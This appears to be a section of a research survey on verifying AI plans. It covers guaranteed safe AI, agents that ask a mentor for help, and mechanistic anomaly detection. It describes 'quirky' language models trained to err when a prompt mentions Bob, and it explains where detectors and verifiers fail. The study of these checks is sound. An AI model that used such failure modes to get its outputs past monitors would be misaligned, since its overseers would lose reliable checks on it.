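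People may not be able to write large world models by hand, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write them as programs. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) tested this on a small set of hand-made situations. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed an automatic validity check, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. The language models tended to invent structure in the games, such as an extra level of bidding. In open-ended situations, they mostly left out things that mattered, such as a person affected by the decision. A verifier could produce a flawless proof about any of the valid but wrong models.

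A verifier may be unable to prove that a plan is safe even when the world model is right. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) measures the complexity of a case by the length of the shortest program that could produce it. It proves that any fixed verifier that never certifies an unsafe case has a complexity threshold above which it can't certify safe cases either. The system would therefore reject some good plans but accept no bad ones, which is a much smaller problem than a wrong world model.

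Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds the best-known attempt to put these ideas into practice, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple directed at first. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) announced that the agency would stop investing in specialised AI systems and expand its mathematical tools instead, because general AI systems had advanced so quickly. As part of this change, the agency cancelled the part of the programme meant to produce a general-purpose workflow, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. In 2026 it said that the first applications would probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics. Engineers design software and chips to precise specifications, so a world model of them should be easier to get right than one of a kitchen.

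*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues that an agent should refine its predictive model as it acts while building a simpler version that a verifier can analyse. It cites earlier work that measured the error such simplification introduces. For a new plan, that measurement would have to cover the situations the plan leads to.

Of the approaches in this section, guaranteed safe AI could allow the most new plans. It can accept any method, however strange, if the verifier can prove that the result is acceptable. But it can do so only where the designer can justify the world model.

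### Asking for help

A system can also avoid relying on a doubtful forecast by asking someone what to do. It needs some kind of help or prior knowledge if mistakes can be permanent. Suppose it faces two untried actions, one leading to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster. If it can learn only by trying them, no algorithm can do better than guessing.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study an agent that can ask a mentor for the right action. They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor would never cause one. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions. Knowing the right action in one region doesn't help the agent choose in another, so an agent that asks too rarely has to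 guess in most of them.

Better guarantees are possible if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The algorithm learns a policy from the mentor's answers. In each new situation, it determines which action this policy would take and finds the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action. If the two situations are too different, the agent asks the mentor. Over a long enough run, the extra risk of catastrophe compared with the mentor and the share of steps on which the agent asks both approach zero.

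*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward in a world where some actions can't be undone. The limit on the number of questions over T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of measurements that describe a situation. Leaving out constant factors, the limit for a million steps rises from about 32,000 questions when n is 1 to about 530,000 when n is 10.

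Both results assume local generalisation, meaning that an action the mentor recommends in one situation is almost as safe in a similar one. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually carry similar risks. If the risk jumps at 3 mm, the measure of similarity has to treat the two spots as very different. The agent therefore needs a measure of similarity that reflects what matters, but it doesn't need a full description of what matters.

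Much depends on this assumption. In a forum discussion, *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, one commenter suggested having a factory robot shut down whenever its camera image differed too much from its training data. Another replied that a new machine controlled by AI might look enough like ordinary factory equipment that the robot would keep running, although it had never learned how to behave around such a machine. Similarly, a refrigerator at the wrong temperature looks much like one at the right temperature. If the agent's measure of distance reflects only appearances, it won't ask in cases like these.

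Asking about actions avoids the need to forecast outcomes, but it brings back much of conservative planning. The agent acts alone only when its action resembles one that the mentor chose in a similar situation. It can use a new method if the mentor already knows it, but the proofs don't support using one that the mentor would never have chosen. The mentor also has to be good, because a chef who has never cooked sous vide may confidently give a wrong answer about a sealed bag.

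*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent do nothing instead. Doing nothing earns 0, while acting earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. Acting is known to be worthwhile in one familiar situation, and the paper assumes that the reward can change only gradually as situations become less familiar. The algorithm experiments within a limited region around the familiar situation and stops acting where the evidence shows that it is harmful.

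They also prove that this can't work if every situation is far from familiar. If the reward can fall by 1 for each unit of distance, acting at a distance of 100 might earn 1 or lose 99. The agent can't learn which by doing nothing, so its only safe choice is never to act. It can accept new plans near the edge of what it knows, where a mistake would be tolerable, and gradually extend its knowledge outward, but it has to reject plans that go far beyond that edge.

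### Checking how a model reached its forecast

In 2022, Christiano proposed a different kind of check, mechanistic anomaly detection. It examines the computation inside a model to find out whether the model produced a familiar output for the usual reasons. In the diamond example, a system's prediction that the camera will show the diamond might normally be based on a prediction that the diamond will be in the room. If it were based instead on a prediction that someone will put a photograph in front of the camera, the output would look normal even though the reason for it was new.

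The method is meant to detect forecasts that nobody should trust. It doesn't improve them, and so far it comes without a guarantee. It is attractive for end-state conservatism because an unfamiliar plan could pass as long as the model forecast its result in a familiar way. For example, a model might forecast that stews will be safe by working out how heat affects bacteria, then use the same reasoning to forecast that food cooked in a sealed bag will be safe.

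*Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) describes an early test. Researchers trained "quirky" language models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and to make systematic errors when it mentioned Bob. They recorded signals from every layer of a model while it answered easy questions for Alice, then measured how far the signals for harder questions departed from that normal pattern. This detector had to tell Bob's hard questions from Alice's without having seen an example of either, much as a system would have to judge new plans using only familiar ones.

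Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tested detectors using many internal signals and scoring methods. Some separated normal from abnormal answers well on particular tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. They conclude that the technique may be useful when little is at stake but needs further advances before it can be relied on when more is at stake. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) instead estimates whether a new output depends on the model's learned parameters in the same way as trusted examples do.

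Even a perfect detector would miss some wrong forecasts, because a model's usual reason for a forecast can be a bad one. Suppose a restaurant's world model forecasts that every dish will have a toxin-free filling because every filling in its records was toxin-free. If it forecasts the same for filling stored in a sealed bag on a shelf, the detector would miss any error because the model produced the forecast in its usual way. The detector would be more likely to catch a wrong forecast from a model that normally tracked heat and storage but ignored them when they took unfamiliar values. How many good new plans would pass is also unknown, since a model may need unfamiliar reasoning to forecast an unfamiliar plan correctly.
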